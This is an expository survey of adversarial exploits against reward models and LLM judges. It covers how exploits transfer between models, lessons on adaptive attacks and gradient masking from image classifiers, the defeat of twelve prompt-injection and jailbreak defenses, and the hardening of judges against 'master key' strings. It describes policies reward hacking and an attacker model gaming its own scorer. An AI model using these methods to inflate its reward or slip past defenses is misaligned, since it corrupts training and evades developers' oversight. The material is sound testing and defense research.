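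The reward models diverged once they were used to select outputs. When picking the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. The outputs a model scored highest also got much lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed than from models with the same one, and this gap persisted in larger models. As policy training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less.

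In terms of the linear example, $\rho$ is higher for two reward models from the same pretraining run. Reward models built on one base can share an error that no other family has, so whether an error counts as private depends on which models are compared.

Underspecification also explains why the attacker in Bukharin and colleagues' simulation could make two reward models disagree even though they differed only in their random seed.

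### Why ensembles help only in part

If all errors were private, averaging enough reward models would remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models in ensembles of five and used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. Summaries selected by a single model of the largest size won 85.3% of comparisons on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members came from five different pretraining runs. The more varied ensemble did better, as the linear example predicts for a lower $\rho$.

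However, averaging can't remove the shared part. In the example, an attack of size 2 on the average of infinitely many models still gains $2\sqrt{0.3} \approx 1.10$, which is more than the exploit loses. Using the lowest of the five scores wouldn't help either, because the attack on the average raises all five by the same 1.33. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were generally small, and the minimum did worse overall.

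Researchers found five exploits that worked on every member of an ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists, which appeared in about half of the outputs for three of the five members and for the ensemble itself. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries about twice as long as before and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

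An ensemble of reward models can reveal an error only if the models' scores differ. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that some policies in their experiments had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

### Common biases in preference data

Many public reward models are trained on the same preference pairs, or on pairs collected in similar ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four scalar reward models built on different Gemma and Llama models, all trained on the same Skywork dataset. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three annotators.

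The reward models disagreed with the annotators on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Across the five features in the study, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with the annotators' choices.

The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn a strong preference from this slight imbalance. The imbalance was larger for lists and similar structure, at 65.5%, but the annotators liked structure too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. A feature that many reward models favor is an exploit only to the extent that it doesn't improve the response.

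Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their results over the four models, so the averages don't show how evenly the models share each bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report results for each model separately in *One Bias After Another*. They tested three Skywork models that share a training pipeline, one model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa, a small text classifier.

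All five models shared some errors. Each preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure." Each also tended to prefer a wrong answer when the user suggested it, even on questions where it ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. The rate of this second error ranged from 24% to 63% across the five models, and from 24% to 43% across the three Skywork models. An exploit based on agreement with the user should therefore work on all five, but more often on some than on others.

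With length, even the direction of the bias varies between models. The DeBERTa model gives wordy answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalize wordiness so strongly that they sometimes rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Padding a wrong answer would therefore raise its score on the DeBERTa model and tend to lower it on those newer models.

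Fein and colleagues also provide a test of the linear example's main assumption, that errors are perpendicular to quality. For each bias, they took a model's internal representations of responses with and without the feature, such as hedged and direct answers, and computed the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every representation $h$ before the final score:

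$$h_{new} = h - (p^\top h)\, p$$

In most cases, this reduced the bias related to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. It barely affected general accuracy, which fell from 70.1% to at worst 69.3% on RewardBench 2. It failed for agreement with the user, because any change that made a model side less often with mistaken users also made it side less often with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. The assumption is therefore reasonable for some errors, but others are tied to quality.

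### A common base model

The base model also affects a reward model's preferences, even when the preference data stay the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama and Gemma bases with identical data and settings. They then used these models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference before preference training.

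With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed it, though reward models based on Qwen still differed from both other families.

A preference for "freedom" over "love" is only indirect evidence about transfer, because it isn't an exploit. It does show that reward models can inherit traits from their base model's family that reward models built on another family lack. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model or its relatives, even among reward models whose preference data come from the same source. The data have a separate effect, since models trained on preference pairs from Tulu, a family of open chat models, favored Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork's pairs did.

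The overall effect of the base model is harder to estimate. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly ten reward models ranked their vocabularies. But the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard accounted for most of the similarity between them, and adding the base model to the analysis explained only a little more.

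The same ten reward models also ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had rated. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ratings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* therefore points to substantial shared departures from the human ratings, because models that departed in unrelated ways would agree with each other less than with the humans. Some of these departures may not be errors, since the visitors saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

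The models' rankings agreed less at the very top. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Searches for exploits target these extremes, so the exploits they find may transfer less well than one would expect from the overall correlation.

### Common tokenizers and chat templates

Reward models built on the same base model usually share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a chat template, which marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. An exploit that depends on either may not work on a model with a different tokenizer or template.

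The gibberish found by Zhang and colleagues suggests why exploits might carry over only in part. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the attack converts the scrambled tokens back into text before the reward model scores them, so a tester could submit the same text to any other model. One attack on the Llama-based model relied on reserved tokens from Llama's vocabulary. A Qwen-based model would probably split these into ordinary fragments, which may not have the same effect. The other attack produced programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat," which don't depend on one family's reserved tokens. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either kind of gibberish from the Llama-based model on the Qwen-based model.

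The two attacks found different patterns on the same reward model, so finding different patterns on two models doesn't prove that the models have different weaknesses, although such studies are commonly misread that way. To show that the weaknesses differ, researchers need to replay the patterns found on one model against the other.

The transfer results for judges are consistent with an effect of the tokenizer or chat template but don't isolate it. As the previous section described, strings from Llama judges fooled the Llama-based Omni-Judge far more often than strings from other families did. These judges share a tokenizer and much of their pretraining, and any shared feature could be responsible. Training one base model with two chat templates and replaying exploits between the two versions would separate the template's effect from the others.

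### The comparison with image classifiers

Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers long before they studied it in reward models. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and the altered image often fools other classifiers too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. Classifiers trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features fools many classifiers.

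The main experiment started with ordinary photographs. The researchers altered each one slightly so that a classifier mistook it for another class, such as a dog for a cat, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabeled throughout. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images labeled 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The slight changes that made the first classifier mistake a dog for a cat must therefore have contained information useful for recognizing real cats.

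Ilyas and colleagues then trained five classifier designs on a dataset of this kind. The designs that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to altered images transferred from the original classifier, as the explanation predicts. But the explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built altered images that don't transfer and that a new classifier can't learn anything useful from.

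*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists non-robust features, similar boundaries between classes, and similar model designs as possible causes of transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, which would make them less strange than they seem.

The shared-feature account fits some reward model exploits well. Jargon was slightly more common in chosen responses, so training on those pairs would push reward models toward the same shortcut. Unlike image labels, which are mostly correct, preference labels can reflect the annotator's own bias, so a feature may predict the label without predicting quality.

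Patterns in the preference data don't explain other exploits well. In the helpfulness data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so list format by itself didn't predict the label, yet policies trained on several of their reward models adopted it. Reserved tokens don't occur in ordinary text, so preference pairs are unlikely to have taught a reward model to favor them. Underspecification explains such cases better, because the training data don't determine how this text should be scored. When reward models score it in the same way, perhaps because they share a base model, an exploit can transfer even without any support in the preference data.

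Researchers could test this directly with a version of the relabeling experiment. They would take exploits from one reward model, label them as chosen responses, train a new reward model on these pairs alone, and check whether it ranks ordinary responses better than chance. If it did, the exploits would contain information about quality.

### How selection changes the measured transfer

Adv-RM's reward discourages transfer to the second reward model in its search, as the previous section explained. The linear example shows that the effect extends to other models as well. Suppose the attacker maximizes A's score minus B's, with equal weights. The shared direction $s$ cancels:

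$$e_A - e_B = \sqrt{1-\rho}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

The best attack of size 2 now gains 1.18 on model A and loses 1.18 on model B. On a third model not used in the search, it gains exactly zero, even though that model's errors overlap with A's as much as before. Adv-RM gives the second model more weight than the target, which steers the attacker even further from shared errors. Bukharin and colleagues found that exploits didn't transfer between the two Nemotron models. This is therefore weak evidence that those models share few errors, even where the search used some other model as its second one.

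Other selection rules favor transfer between models, though sometimes only indirectly. AdvJudge-Zero's ranking favors strings that work on many questions, which are more likely to reflect a weakness that other judges share, such as accepting an opening phrase as a solution. But a string can work on every question and still fool only one judge.

Searching against several source models at once favors errors the models share. In the linear example, an exploit found on one model gains 0.60 on a new model, one found on the average of five gains 0.90, and one found on the average of 12 gains just over 1.0, enough to offset the loss of quality. A tester who wants an exploit suite that works on unfamiliar reward models should therefore build it from many source models.

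The gold score can also miss shared errors, since an exploit may fool the model that supplies it. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they evaluated policies with two models. PaLM 2, which had not learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, revealed more reward hacking than a model that had. The exploits that a related evaluator misses are the ones most likely to fool other reward models trained on the same data, so a study that relies on such an evaluator will tend to underestimate transfer.

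## What adversarial machine learning learned about adaptive attacks

Researchers who defended image classifiers faced the same choice between replaying known attacks and searching for new ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) traces research on attacking classifiers to work on linear models in the mid-2000s. Interest grew after 2013, when researchers showed that neural networks were vulnerable to the tiny image changes described in the previous section. In the usual test, the attacker may make only such changes. A classifier's accuracy under attack is the share of images it still labels correctly. Many defenses did well against the attacks their authors tried but failed against attacks designed specifically to break them.

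### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting altered images, taken from seven papers, against attackers with different knowledge. One attacker didn't know that a detector existed and attacked the undefended classifier, which is close to replaying a fixed suite. Another knew everything about the detector, and none of the ten methods withstood that attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

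One detector worked by adding an extra class for altered images to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the images that fooled the undefended classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and had to change the images only 10% more on average than for the undefended one. They also trained their own copy of the defended classifier on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original defended classifier 98% of the time. Transferred attacks can be a strong test if the source model has the same defense as the target.

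Another detector used statistical differences between ordinary and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced these to the borders of the images, where pixels are almost always black in ordinary digits but slightly brighter after a typical attack. The difference didn't exist in color photographs. The detector relied on a side effect of existing attacks, and an attack that avoided this effect also avoided detection.

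The most robust detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose labels varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack's objective changed too erratically for a gradient search to follow. They replaced it with one that required an image to fool many randomized versions of the classifier at once, and the success rate rose to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the defense mostly worked. The detector did force the attacker to make larger changes, about five times larger for photographs, but people still couldn't see them.

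### Gradient masking in one dimension

A search can also fail because the defense hides the direction in which to search. As an invented example, suppose that a single number $x$ describes an image, and that a classifier labels it a cat when its score is above zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - 4x$$

The image starts at $x = 0$ with a score of 1, and the attacker may raise $x$ to at most 0.3. The score's slope is −4, so a gradient search raises $x$. At 0.3 the score is −0.2, and the classifier no longer labels the image a cat.

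Now the defender rounds the score to the nearest 0.1. The rounded score is flat except where it jumps, so its slope at $x = 0$ is zero and a gradient search starting there doesn't move. But at $x = 0.3$ the rounded score is still −0.2, and the label is still wrong. Removing the gradient without fixing the mistake is called gradient masking.

Other searches still find the mistake. A tester can compare the rounded scores at 0 and 0.05, which are 1.0 and 0.8, and estimate the slope from the difference. A tester with the model's code can compute the slope with the rounding removed, then check the result with the rounding restored. A tester can also attack a copy of the classifier that doesn't round and transfer the result, $x = 0.3$, to the one that does. A judge's yes/no verdict is an extreme case of rounding, and the logit gap is the unrounded score.

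The example also explains why a transferred attack that outperforms a direct one is a common warning sign. An attacker with full access to a model can do everything an attacker without access can, including submit $x = 0.3$, so under the same limits the best direct attack is at least as strong as any transferred one. If a direct attack does worse, its search has missed exploits, and its low success rate reflects a fault in the search.

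Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

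One of these defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. The original paper combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under its own direct attack. Images that fooled a different classifier reduced the accuracy to 67%, which showed that the direct attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps between zero and one with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool.

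According to Athalye and colleagues, a gradient search may also be faulty if random guessing finds exploits that it misses, or if allowing larger changes does not raise its success rate. The gradient search by Tiwari and colleagues on the Qwen process reward model showed a similar sign, because it failed where a trained policy succeeded.

### A classifier that learned to weaken the attack

Gradient masking can also develop in training without anyone designing it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied a photograph classifier trained on attacks against itself. Each attack followed the gradient for only one step, to save computation. After training, the classifier's error rate under the same kind of attack was 26.6%, not far above the 22.0% on unaltered images. But its error rate was 36.3% under one-step attacks transferred from another classifier,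 and 64.8% under direct attacks when the researchers made a small random change to the image before computing the gradient.

The training had given the classifier two ways to reduce its error on attacked images. It could learn to label them correctly, or it could develop gradients so misleading that the attack produced harmless images. It had largely done the second, which Tramèr and colleagues compare to reward hacking.

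They then trained classifiers partly on attacks made against other, fixed models, so the classifier being trained couldn't influence the attacks' strength. The highest error rate caused by attacks transferred from models not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. Direct attacks that used the random change or several steps did about as much damage as before. Robustness to attacks transferred from new models is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a direct search.

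One of these classifiers served as a baseline in a 2017 competition between attacks and defenses. The winning defense had an average accuracy of 95.3% over all submitted attacks, but its accuracy on some was as low as 11.8%. An average over many attacks can therefore hide the one that a policy would converge on.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and reduced each one's accuracy under attack below its published figure. One fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Others stayed partly robust, such as one that fell from 55% to 37%. They needed no new techniques, because the people who ran the earlier tests had mostly applied existing ones badly.

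Some attacks used to test defenses had optimized the wrong objective. One detector flagged an image if random noise changed the classifier's scores in an unusual way, which can happen when the classifier is unstable or overconfident. The published adaptive attack made its images stable under noise but still pushed the classifier's confidence as high as possible, which made them detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the classifier's scores resemble those for an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once the objective also took the noise into account. Its developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

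In another test, two versions of the attack that normally perform about equally well had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found that the test's code omitted a standard step that keeps every move of the search the same size.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test meant to prevent such mistakes. It combines three attacks that use gradients with one that uses only the classifier's scores, and it needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

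The RobustBench leaderboard adopted the test. It lists more than 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and gives each one's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate of its accuracy. The second figure is necessary because a standard attack can miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked four of the defenses that Croce and Hein tested, and they completely broke two on which AutoAttack only partly succeeded. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Croce and Hein also describe their test as a minimum.

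Image classifiers still have no fully satisfactory defense against adversarial attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on attacks still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that weren't used in training. Defenses with mathematical guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to see.

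### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in defenses for language models. They tested twelve defenses against either jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, or prompt injections, in which text from a third party redirects the model. Earlier evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, usually on fixed collections of attacks or under general-purpose searches with small budgets.

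The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, keeping the best and revising them. In one version, reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which makes five attempts in a row and receives the result of each. In another, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a second model rates them from 1 to 10. The researchers also used a gradient search on one defense and held a contest with more than 500 people.

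The table shows attack success rates for the seven defenses tested with the rewriting search on several language models. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools such as email and calendars.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
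| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defense, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

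On the other five defenses, the adaptive attacks did at least as well. They raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from the published 2% to 96%. They succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a protective prompt, and in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which also rely on training. They also bypassed Data Sentinel, a detector that uses a hidden test phrase, every time.

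Nasr and colleagues summarize their results as attack success rates above 90% for most defenses, but the rates on GPT-5 Mini were between 47% and 81%. Some defenses helped, such as PIGuard, a filter that reduced the success rate on both models in the table. But PIGuard also blocked legitimate work, cutting the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The automated search also missed weaknesses. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But the contest had many people working on each scenario, while the search had only one run. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

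In one experiment, the attacker model exploited the function used to score it. Its task was to make the defended model produce a chosen phrase, and its score rose with the phrase's probability. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. These attacks scored highly but gave no meaningful evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand and warn that automated raters can be fooled too.

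A fixed test can also rank defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore injected text. BCT trains the model's outputs, and ACT trains its internal representations. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded in 4.4% of cases against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. When Shah and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended model, the order reversed, and attacks succeeded in 57.4% of cases against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. The adaptive test used a different benchmark, which may explain part of the change, but BCT also did better overall on the fixed attacks against this model.

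### Where the comparison with reward models fails

The limit on changes to an image makes the attack hard to see and also keeps the correct label the same. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the tester can count any other label as a mistake without further judgment. A search for attacks on a reward model has no such limit. It may produce any text, including text that deserves a high score, so the tester needs a gold score to decide whether an attack is valid.

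One of the checks used on image classifiers also doesn't work on reward models. With no limit on changes, an attack on a classifier should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A success rate below 100% therefore shows that the search is faulty. On a reward model, replacing a bad response with a good one doesn't count as an exploit, and a perfect reward model would have no exploits. If an unlimited search finds none, the search could be faulty or the model could be robust.

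The attacker also differs, because a policy in training has no intent to cause harm and receives only the reward model's scores. It therefore has less information than the attackers in most of these studies, but this may not protect the reward model much. Against MELON on the model Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. The policy also doesn't have to produce a particular outcome, since any exploit that raises the reward will do.

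Athalye and colleagues argue that a test shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computation, because a real attacker can use more. In policy training, however, the developer sets the length of the run and the strength of the KL penalty. The developer can also stop the run, check the gold score and repair the reward model, whereas someone who has released a defense may not learn of an attack until it has done damage. A test with a limited budget is therefore meaningful for a reward model, provided that the budget exceeds that of the planned training run.

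### What carries over to testing reward models

Despite these differences, a tester should design the attack around the defense. If the defense is an ensemble, for example, the tester should search against its combined score. An attack built for an earlier defense is useful mainly as a first check.

An attack's objective has to match the failure it is meant to find, which for a reward model is a high score on a low-quality response. If the search measures quality with a second reward model, it can exploit that model's errors, much as Nasr and colleagues' attacker exploited its scoring function. Reading a sample of the results is a simple safeguard.

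Testers should also try several attack methods and count a prompt as broken if any of them succeeds, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for images. If two methods each succeed on 50 of 100 prompts, with 10 in common, the average success rate is 50%, but the reward model fails on 90 prompts.

A failed attack remains weak evidence of robustness, though some checks make it stronger. The same search should succeed on an undefended model, and Shah and colleagues' attackers did succeed on one almost every time. More computation should barely change the result. For the classifier whose accuracy fell to 37%, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the search steps and restarted the search ten times, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. They concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely.

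### Exploits that no policy would reach

The main objection to worst-case testing is that it can find exploits that no policy would reach. Bukharin and colleagues' comparison of trained attackers with over-optimized policies supports this objection, as does the fact that the KL penalty discourages policies from producing gibberish. A developer who rejected every reward model with a weakness to gibberish might have none left to use, and fixing that weakness could take effort away from fixing weaknesses to flattery or padding.

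However, policies sometimes find exploits that searches miss. When Li and colleagues trained policies against a judge, the policies mostly submitted empty responses, which the search on that judge never tried. The exploits a policy can reach also depend on the length of training, the KL penalty and the starting model, so a weakness that is harmless in one run may matter in another.

The right test therefore depends on the claim. To predict whether a particular training run will go wrong, a tester should use a search that resembles the policy, with a similar starting model and KL penalty but a larger budget. The success rate of a worst-case search would probably overstate the danger. A worst-case search is the right test for a claim that a reward model is robust in general, because that claim also covers policies nobody has trained yet.

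## What happens when a defense is trained on known exploits

Developers who find exploits usually add them to the reward model's training data with the correct label, such as "No" for a yes/no judge or "rejected" in a preference pair. This process, called hardening, nearly always works against the exploits in the training data. Results differ on how far the protection extends to other exploits, partly because studies test it in different ways.

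### Four levels of test

Suppose a developer trains a judge to reject the string "Solution" when it is the whole answer. A tester can then check the judge in four ways, each more demanding than the last.

| Test | What the tester submits | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same exploits | "Solution" | The training worked |
| New examples of the same type | "Here is my answer:" | The judge rejects empty openings in general |
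| New types | A wrong answer with an invented citation | The repair extends to other weaknesses |
| New search | Whatever a search on the hardened judge finds | The remaining exploits are hard to find |

A list of banned strings would pass the first test perfectly and fail the rest. Whether an exploit counts as a new example of a known type or as a new type depends on how the tester groups exploits. For example, a lone colon could count as a very short opening or as its own type.

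Each test also needs a check on good responses, because a judge that always answers "No" never accepts an exploit.

### Master-RM and truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM to resist the kind of opening that had ruined their training run. They started with 160,000 existing cases, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes/no verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it "No". One such response was just a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They checked that none of the ten master keys appeared in this data.

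The table shows false positive rates on the ten strings for three judges built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge | Average | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without further training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 cases | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came before truncated answers were added to the training data. Ordinary training on judging reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although the two trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one, which may explain part of the drop. The drop is surprising because the training verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts the master keys about two thirds of the time.

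The 20,000 additions mattered mainly on NaturalReasoning, the set of open-ended questions, where they reduced the false positive rate from 10.9% to 2.0% for "Thought process:" and from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space. "Thought process:" is a new example of the type in the training data, while a blank space is arguably a new type, since the training data contained full sentences. On the other four benchmarks, the judge without the additions already accepted each string at most 0.5% of the time.

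The additions didn't make the judge too strict. Master-RM agreed with human verdicts about as well as the version without the additions did. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the other version. It was slightly less accurate on one public test of judges and slightly more accurate on a harder one.

With the much larger pool of strings from Li and colleagues, Master-RM's false positive rate was between 2% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. That rate can be compared with the rate for Qwen2.5-RLVR, the judge trained on the 160,000 cases alone, but not with the 0.1% average for single strings. The two judges' rates differed by no more than about one percentage point on any benchmark.

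Master-RM's robustness therefore extended to exploits outside its training data, but the truncated answers contributed little to it except against short openings and punctuation. Zhao and colleagues also note that they didn't cover cues at the end of a solution, such as signs of self-checking.

### Hardening judges on AdvJudge-Zero strings

Li and colleagues used their own strings to harden three judges. For each judge they built 10,000 training examples. Half were correct answers with casual openings such as "So we get", labeled as correct. The other half, labeled as incorrect, were split equally among strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and strings inside a phrase such as "So the answer is". They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. Hardening Omni-Judge took 24 minutes on one H100 processor.

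Each judge was trained only on strings from models in its own family. Omni-Judge, which builds on Llama 3, was trained on 265 strings from Llama models and then tested on 572 held-out strings from Qwen and Gemma models.

They also compared two ways of choosing strings for the training examples. In the simple recipe, every string is equally likely to be chosen. The balanced recipe sorts the strings into nine classes by visible features, such as imitation chat formatting or a copied heading, and gives each class an equal chance of being chosen. The table shows average false positive rates over four benchmarks, where a question counts as a false positive if any string works on it.

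| Judge | Hardening | Own family's strings | Other families' strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| | Simple | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| | Simple | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | None | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| | Simple | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| | Balanced | 2.9% | 0.6% |

On Omni-Judge, the simple recipe stopped all the training strings from working but gave no protection on average against held-out strings. The false positive rate for held-out strings fell from 62% to 40% on grade-school problems from GSM8K, but rose from 34% to 72% on the multi-subject benchmark.

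Almost all the failures on the multi-subject benchmark came from strings that copy the "Reference Answer" heading in the judge's prompt. Only two of the 265 training strings were of this kind, so under the simple recipe they appeared in roughly 25 of the 3,334 training examples that contained a string. The balanced recipe raised that number to about 370, and the false positive rate on this benchmark fell to 17%.

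Many of the held-out strings were therefore new examples of types already in the training data, even though they came from other model families. The balanced recipe made a rare type common in that data, so its 10% result doesn't show how the judge would handle a type with no training examples.

The simple recipe was enough for Qwen3-30B, probably because this judge has one broad weakness, a tendency to accept almost any text that contains no answer. Li and colleagues removed every held-out string with special symbols, role markers, copied headings or verdict words, and the remaining strings still fooled the unhardened Qwen3-30B on 94.5% of questions. For the unhardened Omni-Judge, the same filter reduced the rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, lower than either hardening recipe achieved. When a judge's weaknesses depend on particular formatting, filtering responses may work better than retraining the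 judge.

Li and colleagues also repeated their search on two unhardened models with a different random seed, which produced 3,954 new strings. Omni-Judge's false positive rate was 31% under the simple recipe and 12% under the balanced one, close to the earlier figures. The hardened Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 0.4% to about 10%. The new pool was roughly nine times as large as the one used in that judge's earlier test, so each question had many more chances to count as a failure.

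There is also some evidence that hardening protects against new types of exploit. The hardening data contained no empty responses, but in policy training the hardened Qwen3-30B wrongly rewarded only 74 of them, compared with 11,594 for the unhardened version. These counts exaggerate the change in the judge, because a policy that receives less reward for empty responses also submits fewer of them.

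### Ten strings, chosen in two ways

To separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, Li and colleagues hardened Omni-Judge on smaller sets of strings. They kept the number of training examples at 10,000 and changed only which strings could appear in them.

| Strings used for hardening | False positive rate, other families' strings |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| 5, one from each of five classes | 1.3% |
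| 10, spread over the nine classes | 4.0% |
| 20, spread over the classes | 12.5% |
| 50, spread over the classes | 99.9% |
| 10 that fooled models on the most questions | 98.2% |
| The ten master keys | 15.0% |
| All 265, balanced recipe | 10.0% |

Ten strings spread over the classes gave better protection than all 265. The set of five has the lowest rate in the table, but that judge had simply become stricter. It accepted only 83.5% of correct answers, while the other hardened judges in the table accepted all of them.

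Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on thousands of truncated answers and kept the master keys out of training. Li and colleagues' description of the set of master keys as the Master-RM recipe is therefore misleading.

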